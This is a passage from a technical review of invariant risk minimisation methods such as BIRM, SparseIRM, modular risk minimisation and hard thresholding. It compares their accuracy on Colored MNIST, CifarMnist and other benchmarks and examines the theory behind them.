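The extra term does not contain $\mu$, so the gradient with respect to $\mu$ is the same with and without noise. The improvement presumably comes from another part of the training, such as the prior, the randomness of the sampled penalty, or the way the extra term favours small predictions. Lin and colleagues don't examine which part is responsible.

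BIRM also came first on the two image benchmarks with ResNet-18, but it scored below the oracle on both. On ColoredObject it scored 78.1% (the paper's text gives 78.5%), compared with 73.5% for InvRat, the best of the older methods, and 85.3% for the oracle. On CifarMnist it scored 59.3%, compared with 52.3% for InvRat and 83.7% for the oracle. BIRM thus closed about two fifths of InvRat's gap to the oracle on ColoredObject and just over a fifth on CifarMnist. The remaining gap of 24 points on CifarMnist suggests that the objective did not fully remove the influence of the digit.

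The extra computation is modest because only the classifier has a distribution. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for the small network on Colored MNIST and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18. The method adds no computation at test time, when the network uses a single classifier.

### Independent tests

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, ran BIRM alongside six other versions of IRM on seven datasets, with ten trials each. For the artificial benchmarks, they averaged accuracy over 19 test environments in which the spurious correlation ranged from 5% to 95%. The average rewards consistency, since a model that follows the spurious feature does well at one end of the range and badly at the other. These are some of their results, in per cent:

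| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 49.2 | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| ColoredObject | 41.1 | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| CifarMnist | 40.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| CelebA | 72.4 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

In the CelebA task, the network had to detect smiles, with hair colour as the spurious feature. VLCS combines photographs from four collections, and PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. On these last three datasets, BIRM scored within a point of ERM.

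In Zhang and colleagues' runs, BIRM beat IRMv1 by 0.7 points on ColoredObject and 1.5 on CifarMnist, compared with 6.7 and 8.0 in the original BIRM paper. The gains may have been smaller mainly because IRMv1 did better. Its accuracy varied by only 4 points across test environments on ColoredObject and by 7 on CifarMnist, so it already used the spurious feature very little. Zhang and colleagues also found that switching from full-batch training to small batches on Colored MNIST raised IRMv1's accuracy by 1.2 points, more than the 0.8-point gap between BIRM and IRMv1 under full-batch training.

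The same experiments provide some evidence that BIRM copes with larger networks. When Zhang and colleagues widened the Colored MNIST network beyond 390 units, nearly every method lost accuracy. At 800 units or more, they rank BIRM among the three methods that best combined accuracy with robustness to increased width. The other two were SparseIRM, which limits the number of active weights, and their own method. This is the first evidence on width in this report from a group that does not include Yong Lin or Tong Zhang.

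Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They reasoned that an invariant model should be equally overconfident in every environment. On Colored MNIST, BIRM and IRMv1 each had similar calibration errors in training and testing, while ERM was much more overconfident in testing. On rotated digits, PACS and VLCS, the variance of the calibration error across environments averaged 20.2 for BIRM, 31.1 for IRMv1 and 13.4 for ERM (lower is better). BIRM had the highest variance of the six methods on PACS, although results varied a lot between runs. The accuracies on these three datasets can't be used to rank the methods, because Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training at points chosen to make the accuracies similar.

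Both groups used full datasets, so neither tested BIRM's most striking result, its advantage of 30 points or more with 10,000 images or fewer. The evidence for that result still comes only from the original experiments, which used the same settings for every sample size.

### Posteriors that match without invariance

BIRM works only if invariant features give matching posteriors across environments and spurious features do not. Lin and colleagues' Proposition 2 covers only the first condition. If the feature extractor passes on no spurious features, each environment's posterior converges to the shared one as the sample grows, and the penalty tends to zero. They state, but do not prove, that a penalty will arise if the extractor does pass on spurious features.

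The proof of the first part also assumes that the features have the same distribution in every environment, which invariance alone does not require. For example, one hospital may treat older patients than another even if age has the same relation to the disease in both. The two hospitals' data would then support the same classifier with different degrees of certainty, so the posteriors would have different widths. This problem does not arise on Colored MNIST, where the digits in the two training environments follow the same distribution.

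A more serious gap is that the method puts no distribution over the feature extractor. Suppose the extractor memorises every label and outputs +10 for one class and −10 for the other. If the two environments are equally large and the classes equally common, the classifier receives the same inputs with the same labels in both. The two environments' posteriors are then identical, and the shared posterior matches them because the published formula counts the prior once for each environment. The penalty is zero and the expected loss is close to zero, so the network has a lower objective than the ideal shape rule, even though it may still follow colour on every new image.

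The penalty of 0.091 in the table seems to contradict this only because it depends on a spread set by hand. With 5,000 images in an environment, a classifier below zero would get all 5,000 labels wrong. A posterior fitted to those data would give such values almost no probability, so most of the gradient would disappear. At least in this example, BIRM's protection against complete memorisation therefore comes from noise that is wider than the data justify, which makes it closer to regularisation than to an accurate account of uncertainty.

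The penalty can fail under partial memorisation even when the noise has a fixed width. The network described earlier follows colour and memorises just enough exceptions to be right 90% of the time in both environments. If it is equally confident in all its predictions, the classifier again receives matching data from the two environments. Scaling the outputs so that the averaged gradient is zero in one environment then makes it zero in the other. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the averaged loss would be about 0.42, compared with 0.59 for the shape rule. BIRM's objective would therefore be lower for the network that uses colour.

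The trained networks reached neither of these solutions. With 10,000 images, their training accuracy stayed at 66.7%, well below that of both. BIRM also worked without the one-step approximation, when each environment's posterior came from a separate fit. As with the theorems about IRM, training may not find a solution even if its objective is low. Noise in the classifier may keep a network from memorising while it is still learning its features, even though the objective would permit memorisation later.

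### Other Bayesian approaches

*A Bit More Bayesian* (Xiao, Shen and colleagues, 2021) had already put distributions on the last two layers of a network, so that part of the feature extractor was also uncertain. Unlike BIRM, it penalises differences in the distributions of features and predictions between images of the same class from different environments.

On PACS, they tested the Bayesian layers and the penalty separately, using a pre-trained ResNet-18. The ordinary network averaged 80.3%. Making both layers Bayesian raised this to 83.5% without any invariance penalty, and adding the penalty to ordinary layers gave 83.4%. Both together gave 85.5%. Noise in the weights can therefore help a network on new environments even when no term in the objective depends on the environment. The BIRM experiments lack this comparison between ordinary and Bayesian networks trained without the penalty.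 A third Bayesian layer made almost no difference, and extending the penalty to it lowered accuracy to 85.0%.

The method did poorly in Lin and colleagues' tests, with accuracy of 43–52% on Colored MNIST and 50.2% on CifarMnist. They blame label noise, because images with the same label may show different classes. Colored MNIST supports this explanation. Two images with the same label from different training environments have digits from the same group (0 to 4 or 5 to 9) in 62.5% of cases, but the same colour in 74%. A penalty on differences between such images therefore favours colour over shape. BIRM doesn't have this bias because it compares classifiers, which can allow for a constant rate of wrong labels.

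Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, go further and put distributions on both the feature extractor and the classifier. They start from the IRM constraint instead of a likelihood gap. In each environment, the expected loss plus a term that keeps the classifier's distribution close to its prior must have zero gradient with respect to the classifier's distribution. They mainly aim to handle environments that arrive one after another, such as hospitals that contribute records in turn. The distributions learned from one environment serve as the prior for the next, so the method need not store old data.

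Modelling uncertainty in the feature extractor addresses the gap in BIRM more directly. Memorising individual images usually requires precise weights, so random variation in those weights would disturb the memorised labels before it disturbed a broad pattern. But colour is also a broad pattern and survives such noise at least as well as shape does, so the constraint would still have to reject it. Alesiani and colleagues report results that match or beat earlier methods in most of their settings, but their comparisons test learning from successive environments, not how network size affects the penalty.

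## Can a limit on active weights or features keep spurious features out?

The penalty vanishes because a large network can memorise individual examples. Another remedy is to leave the network too few weights or features to memorise examples, but enough to learn the invariant feature. Researchers have tried removing weights after training, limiting them throughout training, and limiting only the features that the last layer uses.

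### Pruning after dense training

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, proposed modular risk minimisation (MRM). It extends the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a small subnetwork that generalises well when trained alone from the same starting weights. In their version, even a network that relies on a spurious feature contains a subnetwork that does better in new environments. MRM looks for it in three steps:

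1. Train the full network, with or without an invariance penalty.
2. Search for a subnetwork. A mask gives each weight a 1 (keep) or a 0 (remove), and the search adjusts the mask while the trained weights stay fixed. The objective favours masks with few ones.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and train only those.

A small example shows why fewer weights can help. Suppose one invariant feature always equals the label, and ten spurious features each match it 90% of the time, independently of one another. A classifier that weights all eleven equally is right 99.99% of the time in training. If the spurious features match the label only 10% of the time in a new environment, its accuracy falls to 0.2%. A sparse classifier that keeps only the invariant feature is always right in both environments. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues state a similar general result for problems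 where the invariant features contain all the information about the label. Colored MNIST doesn't meet this condition, because its colours follow the flipped labels and its shapes do not.

They also checked that useful subnetworks exist. They trained a network with ERM on a ten-class version of coloured MNIST, then used data with the same distribution as the test environment to search it for a subnetwork that classifies by digit. They found one, so the network had learned something about shape even though it relied on colour. But such data isn't available in a real application. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, criticise MRM for depending on data from outside the training environments. This criticism applies to the check and to an "oracle" variant of MRM, but the standard method can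 run on the training data alone.

Zhou and colleagues' more basic objection is that dense training can end with all the weight on spurious and random features, as they showed for overparameterised linear models. The mask would then remove the weights that could have used the invariant feature, and the retraining in step 3 could not restore them.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, found a case where this happens. Each of their images has a 0 or a 1 in the top half and a 7 or a 9 in the bottom half. In training, either half predicts the label perfectly, but only the bottom half remains reliable in testing. The dense network learned the simpler distinction between 0 and 1 and ignored the bottom half. When the researchers made the top half random, the subnetworks that MRM found did no better than guessing.

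Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case and suggest that MRM needs the spurious feature to be less than fully predictive, say 90%. When the spurious feature fails on some training examples, a network can reduce its training loss by learning the invariant feature. Colored MNIST has many such examples, and MRM helps there.

Wang and colleagues try to target spurious features when pruning. Their method assumes that the spurious feature dominates in training examples with unusually low loss, and it weakens the network's response to those examples during training. On their version of a ten-class coloured digit task, it scored 84.3%, compared with 81.0% for MRM and 62.2% for ERM. They also found that MRM lowered the accuracy of GroupDRO from 31.3% to 29.4% on images of objects pasted onto real scenes.

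### A limit throughout training

SparseIRM, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, applies the limit from the start, so the network never goes through a dense phase. It gives each weight in the feature extractor a mask entry and allows at most $K$ of these entries to be 1:

$$\min_{v,\,\Phi,\,m} L(v,\; m \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m \in \{0,1\}^{d}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i \le K$$

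$\Phi$ stands for the $d$ weights of the feature extractor, $v$ for the classifier's weights, and $L$ for the usual loss plus the invariance penalty. A mask entry of 0 switches off the weight it multiplies.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask that jumps between 0 and 1, and there are far too many masks to try them all. SparseIRM therefore replaces each entry with a probability $s_i$ that the weight is active, and minimises the average objective over random masks:

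$$\min_{v,\,\Phi,\,s} \mathbb{E}_{m \sim s}\big[ L(v,\; m \circ \Phi) \big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad s \in [0,1]^{d}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i \le K$$

This approach comes from *Effective Sparsification of Neural Networks With Global Sparsity Constraint* (2021), a paper on ordinary network compression. A single limit applies to the active weights across all layers, so training can keep more of them in some layers than in others.

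Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a soft mask. For each weight, the entry is $\tilde m_i = \sigma\big( [\ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i} + g_1 - g_0]/\tau \big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution. The result lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with $s_i$, so it has a gradient. A smaller $\tau$ pushes it closer to 0 or 1.
2. Compute the loss and the invariance penalty with this mask.
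3. Take a gradient step for the weights and another for the probabilities.
4. Project the probabilities back onto the allowed set, which means replacing them with the nearest values that meet the limit.

The projection subtracts the same amount from every probability, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, suppose there are four weights, the limit is 2, and the gradient step has produced the values 1.1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 2. Because the total is limited, raising one weight's probability can lower the others. A probability that has fallen to 0 can become positive again if later gradient steps raise it enough.

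In the published algorithm, $K$ is half the number of weights and every probability starts at 1, so the first projection lowers them all to about 0.5. With $\tau = 1$, each mask entry is then drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes the feature extractor very noisy at the start of training. The noise shrinks as the probabilities move towards 0 or 1 during training, and a final draw fixes the mask.

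### Accuracy in wide networks

Zhou and colleagues combined both MRM and SparseIRM with the IRMv1 penalty. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Width | 64 | 160 | 256 | 390 | 512 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colored MNIST, 50,000 images** | | | | | | |
| MRM | 62.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 69.3 |
| SparseIRM | 63.5 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| **Colored MNIST, 20,000 images** | | | | | | |
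| MRM | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 62.6 | 53.6 |
| SparseIRM | 64.7 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| **Full Colored MNIST, 50,000 images** | | | | | | |
| MRM | 62.5 | 64.7 | 65.5 | 62.2 | 59.5 | 55.9 |
| SparseIRM | 65.1 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.5 |

SparseIRM improves at every step in width, whereas dense IRMv1 got worse above 160 units on Colored MNIST. With 50,000 images and a width of 640, it comes within a point of the oracle's 74.5%. MRM holds up well on the same task but loses 13 points between widths of 256 and 640 with 20,000 images, which fits the objection that dense training can spoil the search. (Zhou and colleagues describe gaps of up to 40% between SparseIRM and the other methods. The largest in their tables is about 32 points, over IRMv1 with 20,000 images.)

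Training accuracy suggests that SparseIRM works by preventing memorisation. On Full Colored MNIST, shape can explain only about 80% of the labels. At a width of 640, SparseIRM's training accuracy was 79.2%, close to that figure, compared with 89.8% for IRMv1 and 90.0% for MRM.

The number of active weights does not explain this. A network of width 640 has about 661,000 weights. If SparseIRM kept half of them in these runs, as in its published setting, it still had more than six times as many active weights as images, which is ample capacity to memorise. A dense network of width 390 has slightly fewer weights than that, yet it scored only 63.2% with IRMv1. The benefit must come at least partly from which weights remain or from how training selects them, including the noise from the random masks. Training with fixed random masks of the same size would help to separate these explanations.

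The same comparison on ResNet-18 gave these test accuracies in per cent:

| Method | ColoredObject | CifarMnist |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 87.9 | 83.7 |
| ERM | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| Sparse ERM | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| IRMv1 | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| IRMv1 with MRM | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| IRMv1 with SparseIRM | 87.4 | 63.9 |
| REx | 73.8 | 50.1 |
| REx with MRM | 55.7 | 52.6 |
| REx with SparseIRM | 80.3 | 62.7 |

On ColoredObject, SparseIRM with the IRMv1 penalty almost matches the oracle and beats BIRM by 9 points, while pruning after training makes IRMv1 14 points worse. With the REx penalty, however, the same mask closes less than half the gap to the oracle. On CifarMnist, SparseIRM is the best method but remains 20 points below the oracle with either penalty. The limit has therefore not removed all the influence of the digit, unless the sparse network is also worse at recognising the photographs.

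### A probe for colour

Zhou and colleagues looked for colour in the networks' representations, because high test accuracy does not prove that a network ignores colour. They fed new images, in which colour had no relation to the label, to networks of width 640 trained on 50,000 Colored MNIST images. They then trained a separate two-layer network to predict the colour from the representation.

The new network predicted the colour with 89.2% accuracy from the IRMv1 representation, 83.4% from the MRM one and 50.0%, the same as guessing, from the SparseIRM one. With SparseIRM, its accuracy on its own training images was also close to 50%, so the low score was not just a failure to generalise. In a second check, changing an image's colour barely altered the SparseIRM representation but clearly altered the other two.

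The probe is good evidence that SparseIRM removed colour from this network. It is weaker evidence against the other methods, since a classifier can ignore information in its input. MRM's network scored 69.3% on the test environment, so it cannot have relied much on colour.

The mask cannot have achieved this just by deleting the inputs that carry colour. Each Colored MNIST digit appears in one of two colour channels, which also carry its shape, so switching off the red channel would make every red digit invisible. To ignore colour without losing shape, the network has to treat the two channels alike, which requires suitable values for the remaining weights as well as the right mask.

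### Why the limit needs the penalty

Sparse ERM uses the same mask without the invariance penalty, and it barely improves on ordinary ERM. On Colored MNIST at a width of 640, it scored 23.5%, compared with 22.6% for ordinary ERM. With ResNet-18, it gained 2.8 points on ColoredObject and 0.6 on CifarMnist. So neither the limit nor the noise from the masks is enough by itself to keep spurious features out.

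Zhou and colleagues attribute SparseIRM's success to the subnetwork being too small to hold all the spurious and random features, so that it has to select the invariant ones. But a model can go wrong by relying on just one spurious feature, and one as simple as colour in Colored MNIST fits within almost any limit.

A linear example with unlimited data shows how the limit and the penalty divide the work. Let the label be an invariant feature plus noise, each with a variance of 1. A spurious feature copies the label, with added noise of variance 0.1 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. Only one feature may be active:

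| Active feature | Total squared error | InvRat penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 2.00 | 0 |
| Spurious | 0.44 | 0.016 |

Sparse ERM selects the spurious feature because its error is lower. Adding the penalty makes it select the invariant feature once $\lambda$ exceeds about 98. Now suppose there are also thousands of random features and only a few hundred examples. Without a limit, a model could use the random features to fit every label, and its error and penalty would both be zero. The limit prevents this, so the penalty can still exclude the spurious feature.

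Limiting capacity without a penalty could even favour the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues give an overparameterised example in which the invariant relation requires large capacity and the spurious one very little.

### How much data does sparse selection need?

Zhou and colleagues support their method with a theorem about the linear model in which they showed that IRM fails. The theorem assumes that the limit $K$ equals the number of invariant features, $d_{\text{inv}}$. With enough data, the invariant set then has a lower objective than any other set of the same size or smaller. The number of examples needed per environment grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, $d$.

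Du and Banerjee found errors in the proof. The main one concerns the error from estimating each environment's best coefficients on a finite sample. Zhou and colleagues used a bound that is valid when a linear model on the chosen features describes the data correctly. Most of the sets in the comparison leave out some invariant features, so the model is wrong for them and the bound lacks a term. Du and Banerjee's corrected theorem, published in 2025, requires

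$$n \ge O\!\left( \text{poly}(d_{\text{inv}}) \, \log\frac{|\mathcal{E}|\, d}{\delta} \right)$$

examples in each of the $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments. The invariant set then has the lowest objective with probability at least $1-\delta$. The term $\text{poly}(d_{\text{inv}})$ is a polynomial in the number of invariant features.

The proof starts from the InvRat penalty. For a set of features $S$, let $\beta_S$ be the best shared coefficients over the full distributions and $\beta^e_S$ the best coefficients for environment $e$. A hat marks the corresponding value in the sample. The sample penalty splits into three parts:

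$$\sum_e \Big[ \hat R^e(\hat\beta_S) - \hat R^e(\hat\beta^e_S) \Big] = \xi_a(S) - \xi_b(S) + \xi_c(S)$$

- $\xi_c(S) = \sum_e [R^e(\beta_S) - R^e(\beta^e_S)]$ is the true penalty. It is zero for the invariant set. If $S$ contains a spurious feature, it is above a fixed positive number that depends on how much that feature's noise differs between environments.
- $\xi_a(S) = \sum_e [\hat R^e(\hat\beta_S) - R^e(\beta_S)]$ is the sampling error for the shared coefficients.
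- $\xi_b(S) = \sum_e [\hat R^e(\hat\beta^e_S) - R^e(\beta^e_S)]$ is the sampling error for the separate coefficients.

Both sampling errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof has to account for the coefficients being fitted to the same data used to measure their loss. Du and Banerjee do this using the fact that the fitted coefficients cannot have a higher sample loss than the true best ones, whose sample loss is an average of independent terms. Once $n$ is large enough, the sampling errors are too small to offset the true penalty, and any set with a spurious feature has a higher objective than the invariant set.

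A set without spurious features can also be wrong. No set may contain more than $d_{\text{inv}}$ features, so any set other than the correct one leaves out at least one invariant feature. Replacing that feature with a random one raises the loss by the variance the missing feature explained, and this increase is also detectable in a large enough sample.

The logarithm appears because the bounds must hold for all candidate sets at once. With 10,000 features, 10 of them invariant, there are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ sets of size 10. Its natural logarithm is only 77, and doubling the number of features raises it to 84.

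This slow growth depends on keeping the total strength of the spurious and random features fixed as their number grows. In Zhou and colleagues' model, every spurious feature contains a full-strength copy of the label, so adding more spurious features makes the inputs larger. Du and Banerjee show that the bounds then depend on the number of spurious and random features again. They avoid this with scale parameters that can hold the total strength fixed.

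Their analysis also agrees with the experiments on sparse ERM. In this model, neither ERM nor sparse ERM selects only the invariant features, even with unlimited data. IRM can do so with unlimited data whether or not there is a sparsity limit, so the limit matters only for finite samples.

### Thresholding the last layer

The theorem describes the best set of features but gives no fast way to find it. Trying every set is infeasible because there are $3 \times 10^{33}$ of them. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) proves that another estimator with a penalty on the number of features selects the right variables in high dimensions, but the proof covers linear models, and the estimator also requires a search over sets. In general, even deciding whether two environments share a non-trivial invariant solution is NP-hard for linear relationships, so a fast method can only have guarantees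 under additional assumptions.

Du and Banerjee use iterative hard thresholding. After each gradient step on the last layer's weights, this method keeps the $s$ weights with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. If a step gives the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.05 and $s = 2$, the result is 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero still receives a gradient, so its feature can return in a later step.

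They prove that, for the linear model with the IRMv1 penalty, this procedure ends close to the best invariant coefficients. The value of $s$ may be a constant multiple of $d_{\text{inv}}$. The main part of the error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{d_{\text{inv}} \log d / n}$, so quadrupling the sample size halves this part. The bound's second part does not depend explicitly on $n$. This guarantee is weaker than one of selecting exactly the right features, but it applies to an algorithm that people can use.

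In their experiments, they compared thresholding with the SparseIRM mask, both with the IRMv1 penalty. The CifarMnist runs used ResNet-18, and the Full Colored MNIST runs used a fully connected network of width 390:

| Method | CifarMnist test accuracy (%) | Training time relative to ERM (%) | Full Colored MNIST test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 77.9 | 99 | 71.4 |
| ERM | 44.9 | 100 | 28.3 |
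| Sparse ERM | 44.8 | 102 | 29.2 |
| IRMv1 | 52.9 | 100 | 58.9 |
| SparseIRM mask | 57.3 | 123 | 65.2 |
| Thresholding | 62.4 | 104 | 63.0 |

Thresholding takes less computation than the mask because it acts on one layer and needs no probabilities or random masks. It is 5 points more accurate on CifarMnist, but the mask is 2 points more accurate on Full Colored MNIST, so these two tasks don't establish which method is more accurate in general.

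The results are also an independent test of SparseIRM. The mask improved on IRMv1 by 4.4 points on CifarMnist and 6.3 on Full Colored MNIST, compared with 12.6 and, at the same width, 8.3 in Zhou and colleagues' runs. The improvement is therefore real but may be smaller than the original paper suggests. Another independent group, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, had already found that SparseIRM holds up better than most methods in wider networks.

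The mask prevented memorisation in the original experiments but not in Du and Banerjee's. Their network reached 92.2% training accuracy on Full Colored MNIST, compared with 78.4% for Zhou and colleagues' network of the same width. A looser limit is one possible reason for the difference.

### Theory for few features, experiments with many

The theorems assume that invariant features are a small minority and that the limit equals their number or a small multiple of it. In the 2025 experiments, the sparse methods kept 88% of the weights. ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer, so keeping 88% of them would switch off only about 61. The exact theorem's condition would then hold only if about 451 of the 512 were invariant.

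A limit far above $d_{\text{inv}}$ may still be useful. Adding a few random features to the invariant set leaves the true penalty at zero, and adding a spurious one still makes it positive. The argument about sampling errors should therefore hold for somewhat larger sets, given more data. It fails when the limit approaches the number of examples, because a linear model can then fit every label. But 451 and 512 features are both far fewer than the images in a typical benchmark, so the linear theory gives no reason to expect a 10-point gain from removing 61 of the 512.

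The total absolute size of the last layer's weights was 18.7 with IRMv1 and 9.1 with thresholding. Removing the smallest 12% of a set of weights can lower this total by at most 12%, so thresholding must also have changed the remaining weights or led the feature extractor to a different representation. This could explain the gain, but the effect would then be closer to general regularisation than to the selection of invariant features that the theorems describe.

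SparseIRM has a different mismatch with the theory, because its theorem limits the number of features while the method limits the number of weights. These limits are equivalent only if each mask entry switches one input feature on or off, as in the linear model. Du and Banerjee point out that in a deep network, a sparse feature extractor can still produce a dense representation, and SparseIRM's last layer uses all of it. A feature may depend on thousands of weights and remain after half of them are removed. Wang and colleagues note that Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in MRM.

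In *Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) present evidence that this matters. They measured how much each weight's gradient varies between environments, as a sign of how sensitive the weight is to changes in the data. The weights that MRM and SparseIRM kept were almost as sensitive as those they removed. This seems to conflict with the colour probe, but the probe tested one network on one task, and variation in gradients is an indirect measure of whether a network uses a spurious feature.

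Their own method trains the removed weights to predict which environment an image comes from. At intervals, it restores the removed weights that contribute least to this prediction and drops the kept weights that matter least for the label. This can help when environments look different, such as photographs and sketches. Colored MNIST images would give it little information about the environment, because both training environments contain the same digits and equal amounts of red and green. They differ only in how often digit and colour agree (65% and 70%), so even the best possible predictor would identify the environment only 52.5% of the time.

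### When invariant features are many or mixed

A disease may produce many weak signs in a scan, while the hospital's label in the corner is one strong spurious sign. A tight limit would then exclude most of the disease signs but still allow the model to use the label. The penalty might keep the model from using the label, but the model would still be less accurate than one that could use all the disease signs. A higher limit would allow it to use them but require more data, because the sample size in the theorem grows with a power of $d_{\text{inv}}$.

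When features mix invariant and spurious information, a limit can force the classifier to use the spurious part, even if there are only a few features. Suppose a representation has two features, one equal to shape plus colour and the other to shape minus colour. Adding them cancels colour, so a classifier that uses both can be invariant. If the limit allows only one, the classifier has to use colour whichever it keeps. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that each feature is invariant, spurious or random.

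A feature extractor trained together with the sparse last layer could learn to separate shape from colour. Du and Banerjee also recommend their method for pre-trained models, since it requires no changes to the original training. However, a fixed extractor cannot separate features that are already mixed.

A limit on features applies most literally to tabular data, where each column has its own meaning. *RELand* (2023), a system for estimating landmine risk, applies one mask to all the input features and uses a small network from the start instead of pruning a large one. This avoids the search for a subnetwork, but small networks can still fall short on images. At a width of 64, SparseIRM was 9 points below the oracle on Colored MNIST.

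### Choosing the limit without test data

Nobody knows $d_{\text{inv}}$ in a real problem. Du and Banerjee chose the limit by grid search on each dataset and found that small changes to it had little effect. Zhou and colleagues also report that their method is not sensitive to $K$.

Huang and colleagues found larger differences over a wider range. On seven datasets in DomainBed, with a ResNet-50, they removed different shares of the weights and averaged the accuracies in per cent:

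| Weights removed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM | 59.0 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 60.8 |
| SparseIRM | 60.3 | 63.7 | 64.8 | 61.7 |

Dense ERM averaged 63.8% and dense IRM 63.1%, based partly on results from earlier papers. SparseIRM beat ERM by one point at its best setting and scored below it at the other three, though by only 0.1 points when it removed 40% of the weights. Oddly, removing 20% of the weights did more harm than removing 60%, although the lightly pruned network should be closest to the dense one. Differences in training settings may partly explain this, so the comparison with dense networks is less reliable than the comparison between limits.

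A grid search also needs a score to rank the candidates. Accuracy on held-out data from the training environments would favour a limit that lets the spurious feature in. On Colored MNIST, for example, colour predicts the labels there better than shape does. Holding out a whole environment would be a fairer test, but these benchmarks have only two training environments, and the penalty needs at least two to compare.

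Held-out images are more useful if the score measures invariance. A network that follows colour and has memorised the exceptions can have zero penalty on its training images. On held-out images, which it has not memorised, its accuracy would differ by about 10 points between the two environments, while a network that follows shape would do about equally well in both. Limits could be compared by this gap and by the held-out loss, which would rule out networks that guess, and neither measure requires test data.

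## Do ordinary regularisation or other penalties work as well?

Bayesian penalties and sparsity limits make memorisation harder, but so do two much simpler methods: stronger weight decay, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every exception. Lin and colleagues compared both with BIRM on Colored MNIST, using 10,000 training images:

| Method | Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
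|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 0 | no | 95.2 | 21.8 |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | no | 86.4 | 35.6 |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | yes | 84.2 | 41.9 |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | no | 65.3 | 49.8 |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | yes | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| IRMv1 | 0.1 | no | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| BIRM | 0.001 | no | 66.7 | 66.4 |

Without weight decay, IRMv1 scores nearly as badly as ERM did with the same number of images (18.2%). Raising the decay from its usual 0.001 to 0.01 adds 14 points. But random guessing also scores 50%, so reaching that level does not necessarily mean better digit recognition. At 0.1, even the training accuracy is close to 50%, and the network has learned almost nothing.

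The runs with a decay of 0.01 and with BIRM have almost the same training accuracy, but their test accuracies differ by 17 points. If we assume that each network has memorised nothing, and that it follows shape on some images, follows colour on others and guesses on the rest, we can calculate the share of each from its training and test accuracies. With a decay of 0.01, the network follows shape on about 32% of images and colour on 21%. With BIRM, it follows shape on 66% and colour on less than 1%. Preventing memorisation is therefore not enough, because a network can use colour without memorising anything.

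Weight decay does not favour shape over colour, and colour can be detected with smaller weights. Strong decay may also weaken the penalty, because the IRMv1 gradient shrinks along with the network's outputs. If a network relies on colour but gives log-odds of only 0.001, the penalty adds about 0.001 to the objective even with a coefficient of 10,000. Such a network would still fail in the test environment, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the output.

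Lin and colleagues tried weight decay values a factor of ten apart. At 0.001 the network memorises, and at 0.01 it already learns too little about shape. A value in between might do somewhat better, but it would have to avoid both problems.

### Smaller batches

Training on small random batches adds noise to each step, which can also act as regularisation. Most work on IRM and Colored MNIST computes every step on all 50,000 images. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues switched seven IRM methods to batches of about 1,000, and their average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.4%. Three techniques designed to improve training with large batches reached only 67.3% to 67.6%. The gap between the best and worst methods also shrank, from 2.5 points to 1.1.

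These accuracies are also averages over 19 test environments. A network that used only colour would score between 5% and 95% depending on the environment, and 50% on average, so the average reflects only how well a network uses shape. The gap between a network's best and worst environments reflects its use of colour, and would be 90 points if it used only colour. For IRMv1, the gap was 3.4 points with full batches and 2.0 with small ones. By the same calculation as before, small batches raised the share of images the network classified by shape from 69% to 73% and lowered the share it classified by colour from 4% to 2%. Most of the gain therefore came from recognising digits better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the noise in small batches helping training escape poor solutions, which is a different problem from memorisation. They did not test small batches with fewer training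 images, where memorisation matters most.

The wider evaluation also exposed a flaw in the usual test. IRM Game, which trains a classifier for each environment and averages their outputs, beat IRMv1 in the standard test environment, where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, but did worse than IRMv1 where colour disagreed less than 40% of the time. For a fixed network, accuracy changes linearly with the rate of disagreement. Given IRM Game's lower average and its gap of almost 9 points, it had probably learned to use colour in reverse. A network that does this can score well in a single test environment with reversed colours without being invariant.

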